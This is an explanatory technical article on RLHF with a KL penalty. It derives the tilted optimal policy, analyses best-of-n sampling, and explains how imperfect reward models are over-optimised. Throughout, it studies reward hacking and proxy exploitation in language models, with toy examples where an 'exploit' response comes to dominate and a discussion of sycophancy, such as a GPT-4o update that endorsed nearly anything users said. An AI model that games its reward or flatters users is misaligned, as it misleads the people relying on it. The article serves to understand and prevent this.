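# Policies optimised for an imperfect proxy reward under a KL penalty

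## The problem: a learned score, a reference and a penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. Since the score only approximates what people want, developers usually subtract from it a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from an earlier version of itself. The standard penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most implementations used it as of 2026. The strength of the penalty and the choice of the earlier model affect how much errors in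 the score carry over into the trained model.

### Three stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy and written π(y|x). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained one such policy, InstructGPT, from its general language model GPT-3.

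The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then used the resulting supervised model as the starting point for further training and as the reference policy, π_ref, the distribution from which departures are penalised.

In the second stage, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the team split each ranking into all its pairs. It then trained a reward model on these pairs. This network takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the proxy reward r̂. The true reward, r, is the value the designer cares about, which nobody can access directly. Human comparisons provide samples of it but are expensive, so experimenters often use a stronger "gold" model in its place. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, for instance, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward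 model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues also applied a KL penalty at every token (a word or a fragment of one) for departing from the supervised model, to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

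The arrangement predates InstructGPT. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) started the policy at the reference and penalised its KL divergence from it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more for proxy errors, because comparisons between ordinary summaries do little to constrain the score of a very strange one.

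### KL divergence and the objective

To compute the divergence, draw responses from the policy, take the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's, and average:

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], summed over responses y.

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1 has a divergence from the reference of 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. A policy that never produces B has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum in this example.

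The KL divergence rises steeply when the policy favours responses to which the reference assigns little probability. If the reference gives A a probability of only 0.01, a policy that raises it to 0.5 has a divergence of about 1.61 nats. The divergence also depends on whose samples it is averaged over. The penalty in RLHF normally averages over the policy's samples, which gives 0.37 nats in the 0.9/0.1 example, while averaging over the reference's samples gives 0.51. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of proxy objectives, offers a useful rule for larger divergences. Sampling from the reference until a response falls in a chosen set produces a distribution whose divergence from the reference is minus the logarithm of that set's probability. Keeping only the top 5% of responses therefore gives a divergence of about 3 nats.

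Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses from the policy and the whole expression averages over prompts. The penalty coefficient β is the price of one nat in units of proxy reward. In the example with even odds, let A score 1 and B score 0. Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 on A gains 0.4 in expected score and costs 0.37β. At β = 0.5 the move pays; at β = 2 it does not. The best policy overall reweights the reference by the exponential of r̂/β, and its derivation comes in the next section.

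Notation varies between papers and sometimes within one, so a coefficient copied without checking its definition can move the policy the wrong way. Here β multiplies the KL term, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, and λ = 1/β is the inverse temperature. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, multiply the KL term by λ in their general formulation and by 1/λ a few paragraphs later. Gao and colleagues use β for a coefficient in a fitted curve.

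### Where the score comes from and how it goes wrong

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which gives each response a score and sets the probability that a judge prefers response i to response j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))).

Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Developers fit the scores to make the judges' observed choices as likely as possible, treating those choices as noisy. Only differences between scores matter, as Lambert notes, so developers can set the zero point anywhere, and Ouyang and colleagues set the average score of their human demonstrations to 0. The zero point also drops out of the training objective, but the scale still matters, because doubling every score at a fixed β has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

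Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the training group with 69.6% accuracy, while training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That accuracy is respectable, but it was measured on fairly ordinary responses, since most of the comparisons came from supervised policies. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses with unusually high scores.

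Sparse data is one source of error in the learned score. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second a thousand times and the first with the third only once. The third response wins its single comparison with probability 0.27. The data then contain no loss for it, so the likelihood keeps improving as its fitted score rises without limit, and a policy that maximises the score chooses a response whose true reward is 0. In the other 73% of cases, the third response's fitted score falls without limit, but this does no harm because the response was a poor choice anyway. With ten such responses, each compared once with the good one, the chance that at least one wins its comparison and is overrated rises to about 96%.

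The example exaggerates the problem. Real reward models share parameters across responses, and developers commonly train them for a single pass over the data, so scores stay finite. The selection effect remains, though. Among rarely compared responses, maximisation still favours those that the data happen to overrate.

More comparisons reduce random error in the learned scores. If the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model based on the true reward, and the pattern of comparisons stays fixed, the fitted scores converge on the true ones as data accumulate. Systematic error arises when the labels depart from that model, or from how the reward model generalises, and more of the same data may not remove it.

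The standard example of an error in a learned reward is a bias towards length. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, whereas human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. The trained policies also wrote longer summaries than the human-written references. Correcting for length reduced their measured advantage over those references by about 5%, but labellers still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time, so most of the gain was probably real.

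Sometimes the labels themselves are wrong. Lambert points to preference data that favour a supportive or confident tone over accuracy, which encourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. The training run had looked good on the company's metrics, according to *Lecture 9* of Lambert's RLHF course.

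### Exploitation and over-optimisation

Proxy exploitation means gaining proxy reward through the proxy's errors instead of through true reward. It is easily confused with over-optimisation, the regime in which further optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

Suppose training raises the proxy reward by 2 points and the true reward by 1.2, on a common scale. The 0.8-point gap is a sign of exploitation, but the policy has still improved, so stopping earlier would have been a mistake. If further training raises the proxy reward by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.2, over-optimisation has begun. Gao and colleagues rescale proxy and gold scores to make them comparable, then treat the gap between them as an indication of how far the policy exploits the proxy. They also show that exploitation need not lead to over-optimisation. When the proxy equals the true reward plus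 independent noise, and the true reward and noise are both normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected true reward, but by less than the proxy score rises.

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model at a range of KL penalty coefficients and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse while their predicted quality stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

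Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised policy can also score well on new prompts, because it has become better at producing what the reward model scores highly. Evaluating responses to held-out prompts with the same reward model will therefore not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires an independent measurement of the true reward, usually from new human judgements or a stronger model.

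### Best-of-n: optimisation without training

The simplest way to optimise a proxy involves no training at all. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It can compete with far more elaborate methods: OpenAI reports that in WebGPT, its web-browsing question-answering system, best-of-64 outperformed the reinforcement-learning model. It also has a convenient formula for its divergence from the reference, which makes it a useful benchmark:

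KL ≈ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive the formula by replacing each response's score with its percentile under the reference, a number u distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The largest of n such numbers has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density over its own distribution gives ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Converting to percentiles assumes that no single response has appreciable probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the expression, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. In their counterexample, there are two equally likely responses, one better than the other, and the divergence cannot exceed ln 2 however large n becomes.

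| n | Usual formula (nats) | Exact value with two equally likely responses (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.69 |

The formula is usually safe for long free-form text. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.008 nats when n = 64 and δ is one in a million. The formula can be badly wrong for yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also lists it as a bound and gives corresponding bounds for other measures of divergence.

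Best-of-n applies limited optimisation pressure because its divergence from the reference grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI's post reports that, in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning reaches a divergence of around 10 nats before the true objective starts to fall. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-n would take about 60,000 samples per prompt.

### The decisions in order

The reference, the proxy and β together determine one ideal policy, so anyone setting up or judging such an optimisation can start before training by computing that policy, at least on small cases, and seeing which responses it favours. The next step is to interpret β by deciding how large a difference in score should justify a change in behaviour, given how noisy the scores are. The practitioner can then estimate how much true reward is likely to increase for a given KL divergence from the reference,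 measured in nats, and check whether rare, extreme errors in the proxy could cancel the gain.

The answers help in choosing the reference policy, then what to penalise (KL divergence is only one option), and then the value of β. The last step, after training, is to check whether the code applied the penalty in the equation.

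## Computing the policy that the penalty defines

The penalised objective E[r̂] − β · KL(π, π_ref) has an exact solution for each prompt. Call it the tilted policy. It multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its score and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(λ r̂(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(λ r̂(y)) and λ = 1/β.

The prompt x is fixed throughout and drops out of the notation. Z is a different number for each prompt.

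### Deriving the tilted policy

Write the KL divergence as an average log ratio and take β outside the whole expression:

objective = β · E_π[λ r̂(y) − ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Since λ r̂(y) is the logarithm of exp(λ r̂(y)), the two terms combine into one:

objective = β · E_π[ln(π_ref(y) · exp(λ r̂(y)) / π(y))].

By definition the numerator equals Z · π_λ(y). Z is the same for every response, so it comes out of the average:

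objective = β ln Z − β · KL(π, π_λ).

The choice of policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the tilted policy is the unique optimum and the best attainable value is β ln Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, reaches the same result from this property alone, without calculus. The argument needs Z to be finite, which holds when there are finitely many responses or the score has an upper limit. Dymetman traces the formula through control theory and reinforcement learning in the 2000s and remarks that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it.

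The last equation also shows how much imperfect training lowers the objective. At β = 2, a policy whose KL divergence from the tilted policy is 0.1 nats falls short of the best objective by exactly 0.2. The penalty, by contrast, uses the divergence from the reference policy. The checks at the end of the process test whether real training gets that close to the tilted policy.

### What the formula does to the odds

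Dividing the probabilities of two responses removes Z:

π_λ(a) / π_λ(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp(λ · (r̂(a) − r̂(b))).

Each extra point of score therefore multiplies the odds by e^λ, which is 1.65 at β = 2 and 7.4 at β = 0.5. Responses with equal scores keep their reference odds, so if one correct proof is four times as common as another with the same score under the reference, it stays four times as common after the tilt. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) uses this property to contrast KL-penalised reinforcement learning with a method that lacks it. A response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability whatever its score.

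At λ = 0 the policy is the reference. As λ grows without limit, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference can produce. Between these extremes, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes, the tilted policies give the best available trade-off between proxy reward and KL. Each tilted policy maximises the penalised objective, so no other policy can have more proxy reward at the same KL. Developers who fix a KL budget instead of a penalty weight get the same family of policies. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) includes a proof that, when the budget binds, the solution is the tilted policy whose λ makes the KL equal the budget.

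Summing over every possible response of a language model is infeasible, but the policy can be approximated using samples from the reference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) samples 8,192 responses per prompt, weights each in proportion to exp(λ r̂), and computes the gold reward and the KL under those weights. This forecasts both quantities for any λ without a training run. However, a response with a reference probability of one in a million appears in fewer than 1% of such pools, and the estimated KL cannot exceed ln 8,192, or about 9 nats, however the samples are weighted. The forecast is therefore least reliable when λ is large and a rare, overrated response could dominate the policy.

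### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the tilted policy as a posterior distribution. The reference policy is the prior, and the evidence is an imagined event, "this response is optimal", which has probability exp(r̂(y)/β) given the response y. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the scores must be zero or below. If they have a maximum, subtracting it from every score ensures this without changing the policy. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the likelihood and normalises, which gives π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z. Training amounts to variational inference, a search among the distributions the network can represent for the one with the smallest KL divergence from that posterior.

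Korbak and colleagues, who read KL-penalised training as Bayesian inference, put more weight on the penalty's role in preventing collapse onto one kind of output. They point out that without a penalty, the optimal policy would produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. They also use this reading to separate two kinds of failure: choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly.

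Errors in the proxy change the target policy itself, and the Bayesian reading does little to correct them because Bayes' rule takes the likelihood as given. If the score overrates a response by 3 points at β = 0.5, the posterior odds in its favour are about 400 times too high, and better inference only reproduces that error more closely. One could treat β as a measure of trust in the score, but it scales every score difference by the same factor, whether the reward model was trained on thousands of similar responses or none. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective gives limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

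Including reward uncertainty in the Bayesian update is a natural repair, but it raises the effective reward of uncertain responses. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with a distribution of possible scores and averages the likelihood over it. Because the exponential is convex, high possible scores count for more than low ones. For a normally distributed score with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward becomes μ + σ²/(2β). Suppose response A certainly deserves 1 point, while B deserves 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.5, B's effective reward is 1.5, so B is preferred to A even though it is worse on average.

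This optimism comes from the exponential likelihood, not from Bayesian decisions in general. The original objective is linear in reward, so averaging it over the uncertainty would credit B with its mean of 0.5. Crediting B with less than its mean requires a further assumption. Hahami and colleagues add an imagined adversary that shifts the reward distribution downwards at a KL cost, which changes the sign of the correction and gives B an effective reward of −0.5. This protects against errors only if the uncertainty estimate is large where the errors occur, and they note that the reward models in an ensemble can share failures.

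### How the rewards change as the penalty weakens

A designer wants to know what happens to the true reward as λ rises. Taking logarithms of the tilted policy gives

ln π_λ(y) = ln π_ref(y) + λ r̂(y) − ln Z.

The derivative of ln Z with respect to λ is the expected score under the current tilted policy, E_λ[r̂]. Each response's probability therefore changes at the rate π_λ(y) · (r̂(y) − E_λ[r̂]). Responses that score above the current average gain probability and the rest lose it. Now take any quantity g that depends on the response, such as its length or its true reward. Multiplying g by these rates and summing gives the covariance between g and the score, a formula that also appears in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025):

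d E_λ[g] / dλ = Cov_λ(g, r̂).

Setting g to the proxy reward and then to the true reward gives the first two lines below. The third comes from substituting the tilted policy into the definition of KL, which gives KL = λ E_λ[r̂] − ln Z, and differentiating with respect to λ, where two terms cancel. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves the third identity for any bounded score.

- d E_λ[r̂] / dλ = Var_λ(r̂)
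- d E_λ[r] / dλ = Cov_λ(r, r̂)
- d KL / dλ = λ · Var_λ(r̂)

A variance cannot be negative, so expected proxy reward rises with λ whatever the quality of the proxy, and a rising training curve is not evidence that the proxy is good. Dividing the first line by the third gives 1/λ, or β, so at the optimum, expected proxy reward increases at a rate of β points per nat of divergence.

The true reward rises exactly when its covariance with the proxy is positive. Dividing the second line by the first gives Cov_λ(r, r̂) / Var_λ(r̂), the slope of an ordinary regression of true reward on proxy reward. A slope of 0.6 means that the next point of proxy reward brings 0.6 points of true reward. The subscript λ means that the regression has to use responses from the policy at its current strength. The regression also has to compare responses to the same prompt, because the policy determines only the responses.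 Pooling across prompts inflates the correlation, since easy prompts produce high scores on both measures.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The ordinary one has a reference probability of 0.90, and its proxy and true rewards are both 0. The good one has a reference probability of 0.099, and both its rewards are 2. The exploit has a reference probability of 0.001, a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of −5. At λ = 1, the three weights are 0.90, 0.099 · e² = 0.732 and 0.001 · e⁵ = 0.148. They sum to Z = 1.780, so the policy's probabilities are 0.506, 0.411 and 0.083. The table below repeats the calculation for other values of λ.

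| λ | β | P(good) | P(exploit) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Covariance of true and proxy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.141 | 0.003 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.228 | 0.010 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.339 | 0.038 | 0.87 | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.411 | 0.083 | 1.24 | 0.41 | −0.94 | 0.66 |
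| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.423 | 0.385 | 2.77 | −1.08 | −4.94 | 2.61 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.191 | 0.777 | 4.27 | −3.51 | −3.71 | 5.19 |

True reward peaks just below λ = 0.8, where the covariance crosses zero. Between λ = 0.8 and λ = 1, the probability of the good response still rises by 0.072, which adds 0.14 points of true reward. The probability of the exploit rises by only 0.046, but that lowers true reward by 0.23 points. At about λ = 1.15, the policy becomes worse than the reference.

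The true reward is almost the same at β = 2 and β = 1, although the two settings lie on opposite sides of the peak. Reducing β from 1 to 0.5 lowers the true reward from 0.41 to −3.5. The proxy reward rises throughout as β decreases, so it doesn't show when the true reward starts to fall.

### Why a correlation under the reference may not last

In this example, true and proxy reward have a correlation of 0.87 under the reference policy, high enough that most people would accept the proxy as a good one. The correlation drops to 0.47 at λ = 0.5, to about zero at λ = 0.8 and to −0.94 at λ = 2. Extrapolating the true reward from its initial slope of 0.33 would give a prediction of 0.86 at λ = 2.

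*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward under a base policy. It says reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than that base policy. This threshold is stricter than the one for over-optimisation. In the example, over-optimisation begins near λ = 0.8 and hacking in this sense begins near λ = 1.15.

Measuring the correlation on a sample makes the problem worse. If a designer labels 500 responses from the reference policy, there is a 61% chance that none of them is the exploit, in which case the measured correlation is exactly 1.

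Average error can mislead in the same way. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a model with one good output and many bad ones, where the bad outputs have a small total probability ε under the base policy. The true reward and the proxy are both 0 for the good output, but for each bad output the true reward is −1 and the proxy is γ. The proxy's mean squared error under the base policy is ε(1 + γ)², which is only 0.004 when ε is 0.001 and γ is 1. Yet the optimised policy gives bad outputs more than half the probability once λγ exceeds ln((1 − ε)/ε), or about 6.9 for these values. They propose correcting the proxy before the final optimisation, using expert labels collected from a distribution built around the optimised policy, with extra weight on responses that policy rarely produces. In their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy,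 this reduced reward hacking, whereas the same correction based on ordinary samples did not. The theory assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the proxy, which they say designers typically cannot verify.

It is possible to forecast the whole change from the reference alone. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the expected value of any bounded quantity g shifts by

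E_λ[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(λ r̂)) / Z.

The covariance is now with the exponential of the score, so a few extreme responses can determine its sign. Shapira and colleagues apply the formula to agreement with a user's false belief. When λ is small, agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses have the higher average score. At larger λ, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can reverse an initial decrease in agreement.

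They also suggest that a base policy that almost never agrees with false beliefs is effectively safe from this amplification, because the shift in a yes-or-no behaviour is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's reference probability. That holds at a fixed, moderate strength, but the other factors in the formula can outweigh a small p(1 − p). In the three-response example, the exploit has a p(1 − p) of about 0.001, yet its probability rises by 0.78 at λ = 2.

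*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compares the correlation between proxy and true reward at early and trained checkpoints in simulated environments, over 30 runs each. The correlation was lower for the trained agents, as the example would suggest, but it was still high, and reward hacking occurred anyway. Only one of the four environments had a negative correlation. The covariance identity does not rule out reward hacking with a positive correlation, since it describes policies that differ only in λ, and ordinary reinforcement learning need not produce such policies. A positive correlation at the end of such a run is therefore less reassuring than the identity alone would suggest.

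### Splitting the reward into a true and a spurious part

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, states a proposition called "Goodhart amplification", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gans writes the penalty coefficient as λ; the version here keeps λ = 1/β. Let q be the probability that a response is truly acceptable, and let s be a spurious feature that the preference data happen to reward. The proxy mixes them:

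r̂ = α q + (1 − α) s, with α between 0 and 1.

Now group the responses by their true quality q. The tilt multiplies the reference probability of each group, before rescaling, by

exp(λ α q) · m(q),

where m(q) is the average of exp(λ(1 − α)s) over the reference's responses of quality q. The left-hand factor always favours better responses. Everything that can go wrong is in m(q).

If the spurious feature is unrelated to quality, m(q) is the same for every group and cancels. The true quality then changes exactly as if the proxy were perfect and the strength were αλ instead of λ. The gain is smaller for a given λ, but it never becomes a loss, because with a perfect proxy the tilt shifts probability towards better responses at every strength. True quality falls only if the spurious feature is stronger among worse responses, by enough to outweigh exp(λ α q). The proposition is an identity that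 covers both cases, so it proves less than its name suggests. The accompanying example shows a case in which true quality falls.

The example has three responses with reference probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their spurious scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. With α = 0.6 the proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rarest and worst response has the highest proxy reward, by 0.02. Under the reference, the average true quality is 0.743, and the correlation between proxy reward and true quality is 0.88. As the penalty vanishes, the policy converges on the worst response and the average true quality falls to 0.4.

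Gans establishes the limit and the existence of a threshold, and the tilted formula gives the values of β at the peak and the threshold. As β falls, true quality first rises to about 0.86, near β = 0.035, as the policy shifts probability away from the mediocre second response. It drops below the reference's 0.743 only when β is under about 0.008. The threshold in the earlier example was about 0.87, roughly a hundred times larger, although in both examples the policy is about 1 nat from its reference at the threshold. Most of the difference arises because the exploit's proxy reward exceeds the good response's by 3 points in the earlier example and by only 0.02 here.

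## Reading the penalty strength through models of noisy choice

To judge a value of β, one has to know which differences in proxy reward it treats as large. Economists have a model of imperfect choice in which a parameter like β sets the size of the noise in a person's decisions. Under this model, logit quantal response, someone facing options with payoffs v_1 to v_n chooses option i with probability

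P(i) = exp(v_i / β) / Σ exp(v_j / β).

A chooser with two options picks the one with the higher payoff 73% of the time if the payoffs differ by β, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3β. The formula is the same as the tilted policy when the reference gives every option the same probability and the payoff is the proxy reward.

### Noise in the payoffs

Luce derived the formula in 1959 from the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what other options are available. In the other standard derivation, which Matějka and McKay (2015) recount in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, people misjudge each payoff by a random amount and choose the option that looks best. The logit formula follows if the error for each option is β · G, where G is drawn independently for each option from the standard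 Gumbel distribution, for which P(G ≤ g) = exp(−exp(−g)).

The formula above follows from comparing exponential waiting times. If G_i is standard Gumbel, exp(−G_i) is an exponentially distributed waiting time with rate 1, so exp(−(v_i/β + G_i)) is one with rate exp(v_i/β). The option that looks best has the largest v_i/β + G_i, and therefore the shortest waiting time. When the waiting times are independent, the probability that a given one is shortest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

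Multiplying each clock's rate by π_ref(y) turns this into the tilted policy. The tilted policy is therefore the distribution of whichever response has the highest value of

r̂(y) + β ln π_ref(y) + β G(y).

The match is exact for the target distribution, but a language model does not generate a response by drawing noise for every possible response and comparing the totals.

Standard Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the noise here has one of about 1.28β. A one-point lead in proxy reward is less than half a standard deviation at β = 2 and nearly eight standard deviations at β = 0.1.

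The term β ln π_ref(y) handicaps responses that the reference rarely produces. The table shows the proxy reward plus this handicap, before noise is added, for the three responses in the earlier example.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Standard deviation of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.21 | −2.63 | −8.82 | 2.57 |
| 1 | −0.11 | −0.31 | −1.91 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.84 | 1.55 | 0.64 |

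At β = 2, the exploit's score before noise is 8.6 points below the ordinary response's, and adding noise rarely closes the gap. The exploit's score equals the ordinary response's at β ≈ 0.74 and the good response's at β ≈ 0.65, and at β = 0.5 it is the highest even before noise is added. Lowering β therefore reduces both the noise in the choice and the influence of the reference policy.

Sampling temperature changes only the noise. Raising the tilted policy's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them leaves the handicap at β ln π_ref(y) but turns the noise into TβG(y). As T falls to zero, the policy settles on the response with the highest total in the table, which is the ordinary one at β = 1 and the exploit at β = 0.5. A cautious temperature cannot undo a β that was too low. (Developers usually apply temperature token by token, which only approximates this.)

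McFadden in 1974 and Yellott in 1977 proved that a random-utility model yields logit choice only if the noise follows an extreme-value distribution, the family that includes the Gumbel. Matějka and McKay remark that nobody had given a clear economic or psychological reason why the noise should follow one. This is a problem for economists who use the formula to describe people, but not for the tilted policy, whose exponential shape follows from the decision to penalise KL divergence.

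### Effort and information

A person can also choose noisily because choosing precisely takes effort. *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000) derives logit choice by assuming that a decision maker must make an effort to avoid mistakes when carrying out an intention, and subtracts the disutility of that effort from the payoff. In the entropy version of this model, the disutility is zero when choices are spread evenly and rises as they become more concentrated. The KL penalty behaves the same way when the reference is uniform over n options, because the KL divergence then equals ln n minus the policy's entropy. Always choosing the same one of 1,000 options incurs a penalty of β ln 1,000, or about 6.9β.

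*Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Evans and Ganesh, 2024) simulates markets with agents meant to reason as imperfectly as people do. It replaces the uniform distribution with an arbitrary prior over actions, which gives the objective used in RLHF.

The noise account and the effort account give the same choice probabilities but different values for the outcome. With n identical options worth v each, the chosen option in the noise account appears to be worth v + β(ln n + 0.58) on average, because the chooser picks the option with the largest noise term. In the effort account, with a KL penalty from the uniform distribution, the best attainable objective is v for any n. Mattsson and Weibull likewise report that their approach, unlike the usual random-utility one, normalises the achieved utility for the number of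 alternatives.

Matějka and McKay explain the noise by a penalty on gathering information. Their decision maker has prior beliefs about the unknown payoffs and can study the options in any way before choosing. The penalty is β times the mutual information, in nats, between the payoffs and what the person learns, which measures how much uncertainty the study removes. At the optimum, each thing the person might learn leads to a different action, so the mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the choice probabilities given the actual payoffs and the person's overall choice probabilities. For any given payoffs, the best choice rule is then a tilted policy whose reference is the person's own average behaviour.

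That reference changes with β. Suppose a safe option yields 0.6 and a risky one yields either 1 or 0 with equal probability. Solving the model gives an overall probability of choosing the risky option of 0.45 at β = 0.2, 0.31 at β = 0.5 and 0.09 at β = 1. At β = 2, studying the options is not worthwhile, so the person always takes the safe one. In KL-penalised training, the developer sets the reference, and it does not change with β.

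A larger difference is that the payoffs in Matějka and McKay's formula are the true ones. A lower β there means that information is easier to acquire, so the decision maker chooses better. In RLHF, lowering β gives the policy no information about the true reward and makes it follow r̂ more closely, including its errors.

Neither account makes the exponential the natural form of noisy choice. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a given prior, other information costs can reproduce the choice probabilities of any model with additive noise.

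### Duplicate and conspicuous options

Debreu objected in 1960 that duplicating an option raises its total probability under logit choice. If a question has two possible answers, "yes" and "no", with equal scores, plain logit choice gives each a probability of one half. Adding a second wording of "yes" with the same score raises the probability of a yes answer to two thirds.

A reference policy can avoid this by splitting its existing probability for "yes" between the two wordings, so that the tilted policy still answers yes half the time. Responses with the same score behave like a single response that has their combined reference probability. The decision maker in Matějka and McKay's model reaches a similar result by ignoring an option known beforehand to have the same payoff as one already available.

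For language the difference is very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100 strings of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Under a uniform reference, a single good answer would need a reward about 1,082β higher than every other string's to have an even chance of being sampled. An entropy bonus alone therefore can't replace a KL penalty towards a competent model.

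The same rule applies to exploits. If an exploit has 1,000 wordings, each with a reference probability of one in a million, they count together as one response with probability 0.001, the same as the exploit in the three-response example. Inspecting the wordings one at a time would make the danger look a thousand times smaller than it is.

Economists have also extended logit choice with something like a reference policy, to account for options that people choose more often than the payoffs explain. In *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) add a bonus δ to the payoff of each focal strategy. A strategy may be focal because it is salient or carries little risk of regret. For any given β, the bonus has the same effect as a reference policy that makes each focal strategy exp(δ/β) times as likely as each non-focal one.

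The implied reference changes with β, while a fixed reference does not. With δ = 1, the implied reference favours focal strategies by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.2. A fixed reference favours them by the same factor at every β, so a large enough score difference overrides it. A developer who wants a preference to survive strong optimisation should therefore put it in the reward, where it scales with everything else, because a preference that is only in the reference is likely to fade relative to the score.

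With a fixed reference and fixed scores, the tilted policy satisfies Luce's axiom, so removing one response leaves the odds between the others unchanged. People's choices often violate the axiom. In the attraction effect, which Kovach and Tserenjigmid cite as well documented, adding an option that is clearly worse than y, but not clearly worse than x, makes people choose y more often.

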